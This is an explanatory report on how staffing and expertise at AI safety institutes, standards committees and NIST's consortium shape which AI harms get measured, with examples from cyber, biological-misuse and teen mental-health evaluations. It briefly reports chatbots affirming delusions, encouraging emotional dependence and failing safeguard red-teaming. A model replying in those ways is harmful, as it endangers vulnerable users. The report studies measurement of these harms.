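# How the expertise inside AI safety institutes and standards bodies affects which harms get measured

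## Safety institutes, standards bodies and what it takes to measure a harm

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks, usually without power to regulate. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), have committees that write technical standards by consensus. Institutes decide which harms to test for, and committees decide which harms a company has to check before it can claim to follow a standard. The fields these people trained in may affect which harms they look for and measure.

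Kimi K3, a chatbot model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, underwent two quite different tests that year. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether it could hack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

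The other examination, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested Kimi K3 and 17 other chatbot configurations in simulated conversations with users aged 13 to 17. Twelve US clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped set 22 criteria for a safe reply. Kimi K3 failed 43.9% of the applicable ratings on acute harm (suicide, self-harm, abuse), 61.5% on medical boundaries such as not giving diagnoses, and 62.7% on romantic talk and emotional dependence. These rates fell to 24.0%, 49.1% and 21.8% when the researchers added an instruction telling the model that its user was a teenager and to put safety first. The rates are high partly because the team tried several versions of each scenario and counted the worst result.

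An official who read only the institutes' assessment would learn about the risk to weakly defended company networks but nothing about the risk to a 15-year-old who asks the same model for a diagnosis. Neither team observed actual harm. The institutes used a simulated network with no active defenders, and the other team used a language model to simulate the teenagers. The institutes say they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, which partly explains their narrow coverage. But when CAISI evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, it listed only cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning as the areas covered.

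### Institutes, consortia and standards committees

A government sets a safety institute's task and recruits its staff. The UK institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It describes itself as a research organisation within a government department in the text beneath *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. The institute's main product is the evaluation, a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to the people who use it.

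In its early statement of method, the AI Safety Institute (2024) defined evaluations more narrowly, as assessments of a system's capabilities. It listed four techniques: automated question sets, red teaming (experts try to break a model's safeguards), tests of AI agents, and "human uplift" studies. Uplift studies involve people, but they measure how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm, compared with a tool such as web search. Measuring a model's effects on its own user requires a different kind of human-subject study. The institute's plans were broader than its definition, since in 2024 it also promised work of this kind under the heading of societal impacts.

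The institute has little legal power. It wrote in 2024 that it was not a regulator, did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and bore no responsibility for companies' decisions to release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access took 17 days to return. The law may change. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the UK government was examining stronger legal protections. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that days later the government tabled a clause, not yet law, that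 would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and its position is less settled. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can therefore no longer check what it measures.

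Here too, companies take part voluntarily. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains that a White House order asks them to share previews of powerful models before release. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

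A consortium is a group of organisations that a public body convenes for joint research. The US example is the AI consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed CAISI. Under the rules in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join. An organisation applies, NIST screens it, and the two sign a research agreement that must name everyone who will take part, even informally. NIST therefore chooses the organisations, which put forward the people. Nothing a consortium produces is binding, but it can indirectly shape binding texts, because one of NIST's task groups writes "zero drafts", preliminary standards that NIST then submits to the private-sector bodies that make standards.

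A standards committee is a group of experts who draft and agree on the text of a standard under the rules of a standards body. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide; CEN and CENELEC are their European equivalents. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which nominate the experts and cast the formal votes. The experts' employers commonly pay for their time.

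A standard is voluntary until a contract, a public buyer or a law refers to it. European harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies, have the strongest legal link. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to prove that it does. Most companies therefore have little reason to check for a harm that the committee left out of the standard, unless the law names it separately.

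### Four stages of measurement

People often speak of a harm as something an institute "covers" or "ignores". In practice it can get some of the way, and four stages mark how far:

1. **Named.** The harm appears in an official or expert list of risks.
2. **Given an indicator.** Someone has defined what to observe and how to score it.
3. **Tested repeatedly.** Someone applies the indicator again and again, to new systems or to new versions of the same one.
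4. **Tied to a threshold or requirement.** A particular result obliges somebody to act, or places the system in a category with consequences.

A harm is measured when it has a defined indicator, a method for observing that indicator, and results that someone collects, so listing it as a risk is not enough.

Biological misuse, in which an AI system helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon, has gone through all four. The AI Safety Institute named it in February 2024, when it made chemical and biological capabilities one of its two areas of work on misuse, alongside hacking. As an early indicator, its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. These questions measure the harm only indirectly, because a model can answer all of them without hurting anyone, and a person who knows microbiology may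 still be unable to make a weapon.

Repeated testing followed in May 2025, when the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institute probed the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute probed again, with meetings about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By then, the testers had shifted from measuring a model's knowledge to measuring how hard that knowledge is to extract. OpenAI is describing its own product, though it discloses many failures.

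The threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. A model has "high" biological capability if it can give meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats, and ChatGPT Agent was the first OpenAI product in that class (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, the same way. The company wrote the threshold and also judges when a model has crossed it. Biological misuse has thus reached the last stage in a voluntary form, which is much weaker than a clause in a harmonised standard.

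Researchers can also make some progress in measuring a harm without a safety institute. *SAFE-Teen* supplies indicators for missed suicide risk, and other researchers have compared successive models on similar ones. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports scores for three OpenAI models on mental health conversations, on a ten-point scale. Crisis detection improved from 8.03 for GPT-4o to 8.95 for the later GPT-5-mini, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. In such a case, the choice of indicator determines whether the harm appears to be shrinking or growing, so the training of the person who chooses it could matter a great deal.

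### Discipline, affiliation and interest

A discipline is a field of training with its own methods and rules of evidence, such as epidemiology, psychology or computer security. An affiliation is the organisation a participant works for or represents. An interest is what that person or organisation stands to gain or lose from the result. A psychologist at a technology company and one at a charity share a discipline and would probably design similar questionnaires, but they may want quite different answers.

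Two studies of chatbots and mental health show that evaluators with clinical training can work for organisations with different commercial interests. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate chatbot conversations: two clinical psychologists, two professional counsellors and two marriage and family therapists. All six worked for Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care to employers and could gain if buyers came to rely on a test it made. In the second study, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played textbook patients in conversation with ChatGPT-5 and found that it affirmed delusional beliefs. Lawes reported for the broadcaster LBC that the psychiatrist, Hamilton Morrin, is a researcher at King's College London. Unlike Spring Health, the university does not sell therapy to employers. The OECD, an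 intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, logged the findings as an incident under the heading *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025).

Public records rarely allow such a comparison. Membership lists usually give employers, which reveal little about discipline, since a bank may send a lawyer, a statistician or a security engineer. Mock and colleagues are unusually clear about discipline because they required a clinical licence from the clinicians they recruited by open advertisement. The evidence for the institutes is thinner. OpenAI described the CAISI team that tested ChatGPT Agent as combining expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security, and the UK team that tested its biological safeguards as combining expertise in red teaming and biosecurity. Those are one company's descriptions of two project teams, from 2025. The Kimi K3 assessment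 includes no staff list. It is reasonable to infer from the kind of tests it included that security specialists ran it, but it would be circular to then use their expertise to explain why those tests were chosen.

People in the same discipline can also disagree, so a committee that adds one psychologist gains only that person's view. When groups of three clinicians rated the same *SAFE-Teen* conversations, their agreement was 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Mock and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in specialty, workplace and training.

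### The claim and its rivals

This section examines whether some harms of AI go unmeasured because the bodies that do the measuring lack experts from the disciplines that study those harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give a reason to expect this in *What Is AI Safety?* They argue that a field's boundaries affect whom the public and politicians treat as an expert, and that AI safety researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to their subject. Their paper is a philosophical argument about what the field ought to include, and it does not count staff at any institution. More direct support comes from the AI Safety Institute, which wrote in 2024 that its initial scope covered significant and plausible risks for which it had in-house capability or a capable partner.

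That sentence is the nearest thing to an admission that expertise sets the agenda, though I would not lean on it too hard.

A government that worries about hacking will write a mandate about it and then hire hacking experts, so the staff list alone can't show whether the expertise or the mandate came first.

Three other explanations for which harms get measured don't depend on a gap in expertise. The first is mandate. An institute tests what its government asked it to test, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that even a larger role in building up Britain's AI testing industry would take the UK institute beyond its remit as a security research body. The second is commercial interest. Companies supply the models voluntarily and employ many of the experts on committees, and they may favour tests of harms that cost them little to fix. The third is ease of measurement. A computer can check whether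 an attack on a network worked, whereas *SAFE-Teen* took clinicians 11 rounds of review to settle the criteria, and they still disagreed about when a criterion applied. All three explanations fit the Kimi K3 case about as well as missing expertise does, so telling them apart requires cases in which one factor changed while the others stayed the same.

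## How a discipline turns a concern into a measurement

Before a concern about AI becomes a number in a report, someone has to notice a problem, define it, choose an instrument, choose whom or what to observe, set a threshold and decide how much evidence is enough. Professional training can affect all six steps, and a harm can be dropped at any of them. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a useful example because researchers from several fields have tried to measure it since 2025, and their results do not fully agree.

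### The six choices

Clinicians often notice a problem because someone brings it to them. Since 2023, chatbot users and especially their relatives have been writing to the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard about the danger to people prone to mental illness. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the first research he wants is case reports, in which a clinician describes a single patient. Medicine has worked this way before, with reports of birth defects from thalidomide coming before the formal studies that confirmed them (Stuff, 2026). People who read model outputs one at a time will notice other things, such as a plainly dangerous answer. But OpenAI concedes that some risks become clear only over time, because the signs are spread across ordinary conversations. Chung and colleagues (2026) found that press reports of psychiatric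 harm from generative AI concentrate on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people, so an official who relied on the press would probably hear little about users who slowly stop seeing their friends.

Defining a harm is harder than it looks. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is the kind of measurement problem social scientists have worked on for over fifty years, in measuring concepts such as ideology and democracy. They separate four levels. The background concept is everything people may mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which states what observable things will count and how they add up. The third level is the instruments, such as scoring rules and instructions for human raters, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. They argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight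 from the vague background concept to an instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only loosely, so the online workers who took part had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

Definitions of dependence differ enough to change which users count as dependent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) measures distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. A contented user who has dropped all their friends would count as dependent under OpenAI's definition but might score low on the second measure. A user with a busy social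 life who would be miserable without the chatbot would probably score high on the second measure but not meet OpenAI's definition.

The instrument may be a questionnaire, a scoring guide or a piece of software. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial filled in the ADS-9, a dependence scale that *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists among the study's measures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead grades attachment from conversation logs. Under its rules, a single statement such as "I can't find myself without you" can count as severe, while comfortable attachment in someone who keeps up other relationships may count as mild. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) adapts a questionnaire on adult attachment and gives it to the language models themselves. Wallach and colleagues warn against naively reusing human tests on models. A model has no partner it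 could fear losing, so it is unclear what its answers measure.

The sample also affects what a study can measure. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* drew on panels that recruit households at random, so its results generalise to English-speaking Americans aged 12 to 21 with internet access. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* used a commercial online panel of 1,805 adults, of whom 35.2% said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support. People who join online panels may well use chatbots more than others do, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much more. Stanford SPIRALS, an interdisciplinary research group, ran tens of thousands of tests on chatbots and also read the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Researchers can use these logs to study how a harm unfolds, but not to estimate how common it is.

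A threshold can change how serious the same data look. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people using a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Those who used AI every day scored about one point higher than those who never did. Doctors typically consider treatment at a score of 10, and the odds of reaching that score were about 30% higher among people who used AI at least daily. Most readers will find the second result more alarming, although both come from the same answers.

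Disciplines also differ in what they count as enough evidence. An engineer who can reproduce a dangerous reply has proved that the failure is possible, and often needs nothing more to start fixing it. A psychologist will want a comparison group. An epidemiologist may have to work without one and instead check whether several imperfect sources agree. These standards are all reasonable, but a committee that knows only one will tend to reject evidence that meets the others.

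### A prompt benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring a model's replies. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark for companionship, built at the AI company Hugging Face. The team searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for posts containing the word "companion", picked 53 detailed personal accounts out of 698, and drew up a list of behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models each wrote four prompts for each of 31 behaviours, and the team removed four poor ones, leaving 368. Software sorts the replies by whether they encourage companionship (by implying that the model has feelings, for instance), maintain a boundary (by suggesting the user talk to a friend) or do neither. Encouraging replies were much more common in all four models tested.

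Such a test is easy to repeat on every new model, and it can reveal that an update has made a chatbot clingier. But it involves no users, so it cannot show that anyone became dependent. It also rests on the assumption that more encouragement means more harm. In trials by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). If the same holds for the replies that *INTIMA* scores, the model with the worst benchmark result may not be the one that creates the most attachment.

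A model can pass every test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so after 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of tests approximates this bound, which is about 0.8% for 368 prompts without a failure.

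Independence is a strong assumption here because prompts written for the same behaviour resemble one another. In the extreme case, where all prompts for a behaviour give the same result, *INTIMA* amounts to 31 tests and the bound rises to about 9%.

### A randomised trial

Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, measured people instead. They randomly assigned 981 adults to nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. After adjustment for time spent, people with the engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed. Someone judging the chatbots by how warm they sounded would probably have predicted the opposite, which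 is a good reason to collect data from users.

Randomisation lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the version of the chatbot. But it doesn't explain why heavier users finished more dependent, because participants chose how long to chat and dependence may have driven the use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT raised dependence at all. The researchers also adjusted the comparison of voices for time spent, which itself depended on the version (4.35 minutes a day for text and 6.16 for the engaging voice). This weakens the comparison, because adjusting for something the treatment has changed gives up part of the protection that random assignment provides.

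Trials of this size also have little chance of catching a rare harm. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would affect 10,000 people among a billion users. By the same arithmetic as before, researchers would have to observe about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The table compares this with a trial of 981 people.

| Harm strikes one user in | People affected among a billion users | People to observe for a 95% chance of one case | Chance that a trial of 981 includes a case |
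|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million | about 300 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 3,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | about 30,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | about 300,000 | 1% |

These figures may not hold for users in general, because trial participants often differ from them. Researchers run trials on consenting adults, for a few weeks. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. MIT Media Lab notes that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, and that researchers may miss its impact when they average over the whole platform.

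### Population surveillance

Epidemiologists use surveillance, the continuous collection of health data on a population, to learn how many people have a condition, who they are and whether the number is rising. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* reported in May 2026 that robust epidemiological data on the use of generative AI for mental health did not yet exist. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes collecting such data systematically, including data on emotional dependence. Partial substitutes are available in the meantime.

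Danish researchers screened the hospital records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several cases in which chatbot use appeared to have done harm, mostly by worsening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Such records can contain rare and severe cases that a trial would miss, but they contain only what staff write down, and they omit lonely people who never see a psychiatrist. Mentions of harmful chatbot use rose over the period studied. Østergaard, who worked on the study, says in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that part of the increase probably reflects greater awareness among staff. Surveys such as the one by Perlis and colleagues reach people outside hospitals. But that survey measured depression, and only at one point in time, so it cannot show whether AI use led to depression or the reverse.

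Seeing a case is also much easier than showing that a chatbot caused it. Suppose ten people in 100,000 would develop some disorder each year without chatbots, and chatbots add one more. To have a 95% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to compare roughly 27 million users with 27 million non-users. Only national registers or the companies' own data approach that size, and even then the two groups would differ in many ways besides chatbot use.

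Companies have the largest samples. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Health Tech World's *Experts issue warning over AI chatbot mental health impact* (2025) put the number of weekly users at around 810 million that December, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people. It depends on software that flags conversations, and when a condition is rare, even good software raises many false alarms. Among 100,000 users, 150 of them attached, a detector that is right 99% of the time for both attached users and everyone else would correctly flag about 149 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Only about one flag in eight would be right. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system but did not publish error rates alongside the estimate.

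### Counting replies and counting people

OpenAI also gives a figure for emotional attachment by message, 0.03%, compared with 0.15% of users. Both can be correct because one counts messages and the other counts people. Suppose 10,000 users send 20 messages each. Of those 200,000 messages, 60 would show signs of attachment. If these were spread at random, they would come from about 60 people, but the 0.15% figure implies that they come from 15 people, who send an average of four each. An official who has only the rate per message cannot distinguish between these situations, which may call for different responses.

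Conversely, a failure rate that looks tiny in a benchmark can mean that a large share of regular users receive a harmful reply. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and a person receives 600 replies in a month, that person has a 45% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply, assuming that failures are independent. To convert between the failure rate per reply and the share of users affected, researchers need to know how much each person uses the chatbot and how much failures cluster, but the benchmark doesn't include this information.

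Dependence is also difficult to measure because it develops in a person over weeks, and each reply may be acceptable on its own. OpenAI reports that its updated model gave the desired response in 97% of more than 1,000 test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. It chose unusually hard conversations, so the remaining 3% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The improvement also doesn't show how many people became less dependent. Clinicians who judged model responses for OpenAI on this and related topics agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so small changes in such scores are hard to trust.

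### Why some questions go unasked

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists at CERN with molecular biologists. The physicists spent much of their time studying the limits and errors of their own detectors, and considered a measurement nearly meaningless without its error. When an experiment failed, the biologists tended to vary the procedure until something worked, and spent less time finding out why it had failed. Knorr Cetina called these settled ways of producing and checking knowledge epistemic cultures. People learn them largely by working alongside others, which is one reason to doubt that a manual can teach them as well as a colleague can.

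Scott Frickel and colleagues used the term "undone science" for research that social movements or civil society groups want but that institutions leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical researchers long neglected until patients' associations drew attention to them. It lists cost and lack of profit among the usual reasons for neglect. *Symposium*, on reproductive biomedicine, adds that industry often funds plenty of research on a product's safety even when some questions about the product go unstudied.

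Chatbot dependence is only partly a case of undone science. Relatives wrote to Østergaard, and some families have sued AI companies, but researchers had begun large studies by 2025. A missing measurement counts as undone science only if someone outside the institutions has asked for it, so the concept is more useful for harms the public has complained about than for harms nobody has noticed yet.

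Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a similar process inside AI safety. They defend a broad definition of the field, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but argue that many researchers use a narrower one in practice. Some reserve the field for catastrophes caused by future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering and count only work that uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks. The choice of definition affects who counts as an expert, what researchers read, whom they work with and which projects get priority. Under the catastrophic definition, a team studying lonely users would first have to explain how its work helps to prevent a disaster.

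The engineering definition need not be so narrow, because many safety engineers study people. In their 2024 policy brief *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese cite investigations of two autonomous vehicle crashes. Both vehicles had appropriate technical safeguards, but their human operators used them rarely or hesitantly.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broader field would still prioritize work on catastrophes if that work did the most to reduce harm. This is reasonable in principle but difficult to apply. To rank projects by the harm they prevent, a funder needs estimates for both catastrophic and other harms, and the harms the field has neglected are the least likely to have them. Their evidence that researchers use the narrow definitions consists mainly of quotations from papers and websites, which show how people describe the field rather than how they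 spend its money.

### Whether methods travel

Engineers can learn to run trials, so an institute full of computer scientists could still measure harms that psychologists study. There is good evidence that methods can move between fields. Kirk and colleagues used a technique from computer science, which alters a model's internal activity, to vary a chatbot's friendliness in small steps, much as a pharmacologist varies a dose. OpenAI, however, relied on outsiders who already knew the method. The New York Times reports that the company had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, and that its safety researchers worked with an MIT team experienced in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

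Tests of dangerous capabilities show what can be lost when a concern becomes a measurement. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want safety researchers to measure harmful capability uplift, the subject of the uplift studies that the AI Safety Institute listed in 2024. They recommend comparing people working without AI, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Uplift is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it, so a value of 5 means that assisted people scored five times as high. If unassisted people score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the model has given someone an entirely new ability. That rule needs care, because the ratio is infinite even when the score with AI is trivial.

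Behavioural scientists usually guard most carefully against false alarms, but in a safety test a missed danger is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, rather than the 80% that is a common target elsewhere. A team that finds no significant difference should not call the model safe until it has shown that any effect is within limits set in advance.

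Published tests fall well short of this. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine tests on harmful tasks, most of them by AI companies. Four give no sample size, and the largest of the others had 100 participants, in groups of 25. Two had groups of ten or fewer. Six of the nine report no significant effect, which is weak reassurance with samples this small. The companies ran trials that lacked much of what makes a trial informative. They may not have had the expertise, or they may have been in a hurry, because a large human study can take months and new models come out faster than that.

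Wallach and colleagues write that anyone can use their framework alone, but that for high-stakes measurements of social concepts it is probably wise to talk to people who know the subject. They expect these conversations to help most when a team defines the concept and when it checks whether the results are valid. In their example of text that demeans social groups, a team might count slurs and animal comparisons but overlook the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which disabled people could point out. Engineers can probably learn to randomise participants and calculate sample sizes fairly quickly, but learning what to include in a questionnaire takes longer and sometimes requires help from someone who has lived with the problem.

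## The NIST consortium: its members and its work

In February 2024 NIST launched its consortium to help the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, work out how to measure AI risks. NIST described the consortium's more than 200 members as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date. The consortium could have provided clinicians or social scientists if the government lacked them, depending on who could join and what NIST asked members to do.

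### Who can join

NIST admits only legal entities to the consortium, which favours people whose employers will pay for their time. An independent psychologist has to find a host organisation, and relatives of people harmed by chatbots would first have to set up an organisation of their own.

Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, and the person who signs must have authority to bind the organisation. This is routine for a company with a legal department but harder for a small charity. If the law bars an organisation from signing such an agreement, NIST may offer it a different one.

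Applicants also have to show technical capability. In the notice inviting applications, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked what expertise each organisation would bring and what products, data or models it would use. Companies could answer the second question more easily. But the capability test did not by itself keep social scientists out, because the 17 kinds of expertise NIST wanted included economic analysis, fairness, psychometrics (the measurement of psychological traits) and socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people who use it.

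As of October 2026, NIST's call for members lists 11 kinds of expertise. It keeps psychometrics and economic analysis from the earlier list and adds security vulnerabilities, but it drops safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red teaming, fairness, socio-technical methods, and teamwork and interaction between people and AI. A psychologist who designs questionnaires can still apply under psychometrics, but a sociologist who studies how landlords use AI to screen tenants would have to apply under a broader heading, such as governance.

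NIST selects complete applications first come, first served, which favours organisations with staff who watch the Federal Register, the US government's journal of official notices. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), more than 600 letters of interest had arrived by 15 January 2024, about ten weeks after the invitation, and NIST then stopped taking new ones. The first cohort had 224 members, so fewer than four in ten letters can have led to a place at launch. NIST planned to wait until the letters covered all the capabilities it needed, but a first-come rule reserves no place for an epidemiologist who hears about the consortium late. Speed matters less now, because NIST reopened applications in May 2026 without a deadline.

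The rule that members must name every participant favours teams that rarely change. A new person cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment to the agreement, so bringing in a psychiatrist for one afternoon would be awkward. The rule also means that NIST knows who takes part, but the list it published in 2024 names only the organisations.

Since 2026 the agreement has also limited what members can say in public about the consortium. They may use one fixed description of their involvement and repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST any planned opinion article for clearance. A member who thinks the consortium has overlooked a harm can therefore raise it internally but needs permission to write about it publicly. The limits affect companies little, because they can still publicise their membership with the fixed description. They affect advocacy groups and academics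 more, because public criticism is one of those members' main sources of influence.

Outsiders have little information about the consortium's work. NIST promised in 2023 that the work would be open and transparent, but FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments (*NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

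### The members of February 2024

NIST's list of the first members has 225 lines but 224 names, because Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, appears twice. The table below sorts the names by type of organisation, using these rules:

- Each name counts once. Two units of the same university count as two entries if NIST listed them separately.
- University research centres and medical schools count as universities.
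- An industry association is a body whose members are mainly companies.
- A name reveals a discipline only if it states the profession of the people the organisation represents. "AI" does not qualify, because it appears in the names of a data company (Scale AI), a policy institute (Centre for the Governance of AI) and a community group (Queer in AI).
- The discipline of every university is unknown, since a university could send someone from any department.

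| Type of organisation | Entries | Share | Names that state a profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 116 | 52% | 0 |
| Non-profits not listed elsewhere | 50 | 22% | 3 |
| Universities | 38 | 17% | Unknown |
| Industry associations | 14 | 6% | 0 |
| Health care providers | 3 | 1% | 0 |
| Government agencies | 3 | 1% | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. OpenAI counts as a company although a non-profit controlled it, and the Partnership on AI counts as a non-profit although its members include companies. Reclassifying a dozen such cases would still leave companies at roughly half of the total.

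Only three of the 224 members have names that state a profession: the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, and the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. Human factors is the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it, and actuaries estimate the frequency and cost of events such as accidents and deaths. Both disciplines are useful for measuring harm to people. The other 221 members' names are not enough to tell which discipline each one brought.

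Many of the consortium's members work on subjects outside engineering. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the Leadership Conference Education Fund and UnidosUS work on civil rights, and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute is part of the US trade union movement. Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, two large hospital systems, also joined, as did Baylor College of Medicine and the federal agency that runs Medicare. Such work is not always clear from a member's name. Backpack Healthcare, for example, provides mental health care to children.

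The list includes no association of psychologists, psychiatrists or epidemiologists. The American Psychological Association, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Public Health Association are all missing, as are the national associations of sociologists and social workers. These absences are only limited evidence that the consortium lacks expertise in these fields. The Association for Computing Machinery, the best-known society of computer scientists, is also missing, although the consortium does not lack computer scientists. Many human factors specialists trained as psychologists, and Johns Hopkins and Emory, both members, have large schools of public health.

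A professional association, unlike a single expert, could ask thousands of psychiatrists whether they had seen patients whose delusions grew worse through talking to a chatbot. No member on the 2024 list was in an obvious position to run such a survey. The consortium had grown to more than 280 organisations by May 2026, so a newer member may be able to run one.

### From five topics to six task groups

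When the consortium launched in 2024, NIST gave it five topics: risk management, synthetic content such as deepfakes, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security. In May 2026, NIST announced six task groups. Based on NIST's descriptions, the table matches each group to the closest original topic and to the harms it could measure.

| Task group, 2026 | Nearest topic, 2024 | Harms it could measure |
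|---|---|---|
| Zero drafts on testing and evaluation | Capability evaluations | None directly; it drafts standards for checking whether a system meets its requirements |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Risk management | Harmful or mistaken replies that human readers can recognise |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Capability evaluations | None directly; it looks for gaps in evaluation methods |
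| BENGAL | Red teaming | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning, vulnerability to attack |
| Documentation cards | Risk management | None directly; it writes templates for describing data, models and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Capability evaluations | Misuse of AI to make chemical or biological weapons |

Half of the groups work on methods or paperwork that could be used for any harm. This might help people measure neglected harms, because a good template for reporting tests is as useful to a psychologist as to a security engineer. But the effect of these groups depends on which harms others decide to test. The methods group is best placed to point out missing harms, since NIST wants it to identify gaps with input from a range of organisations and sectors.

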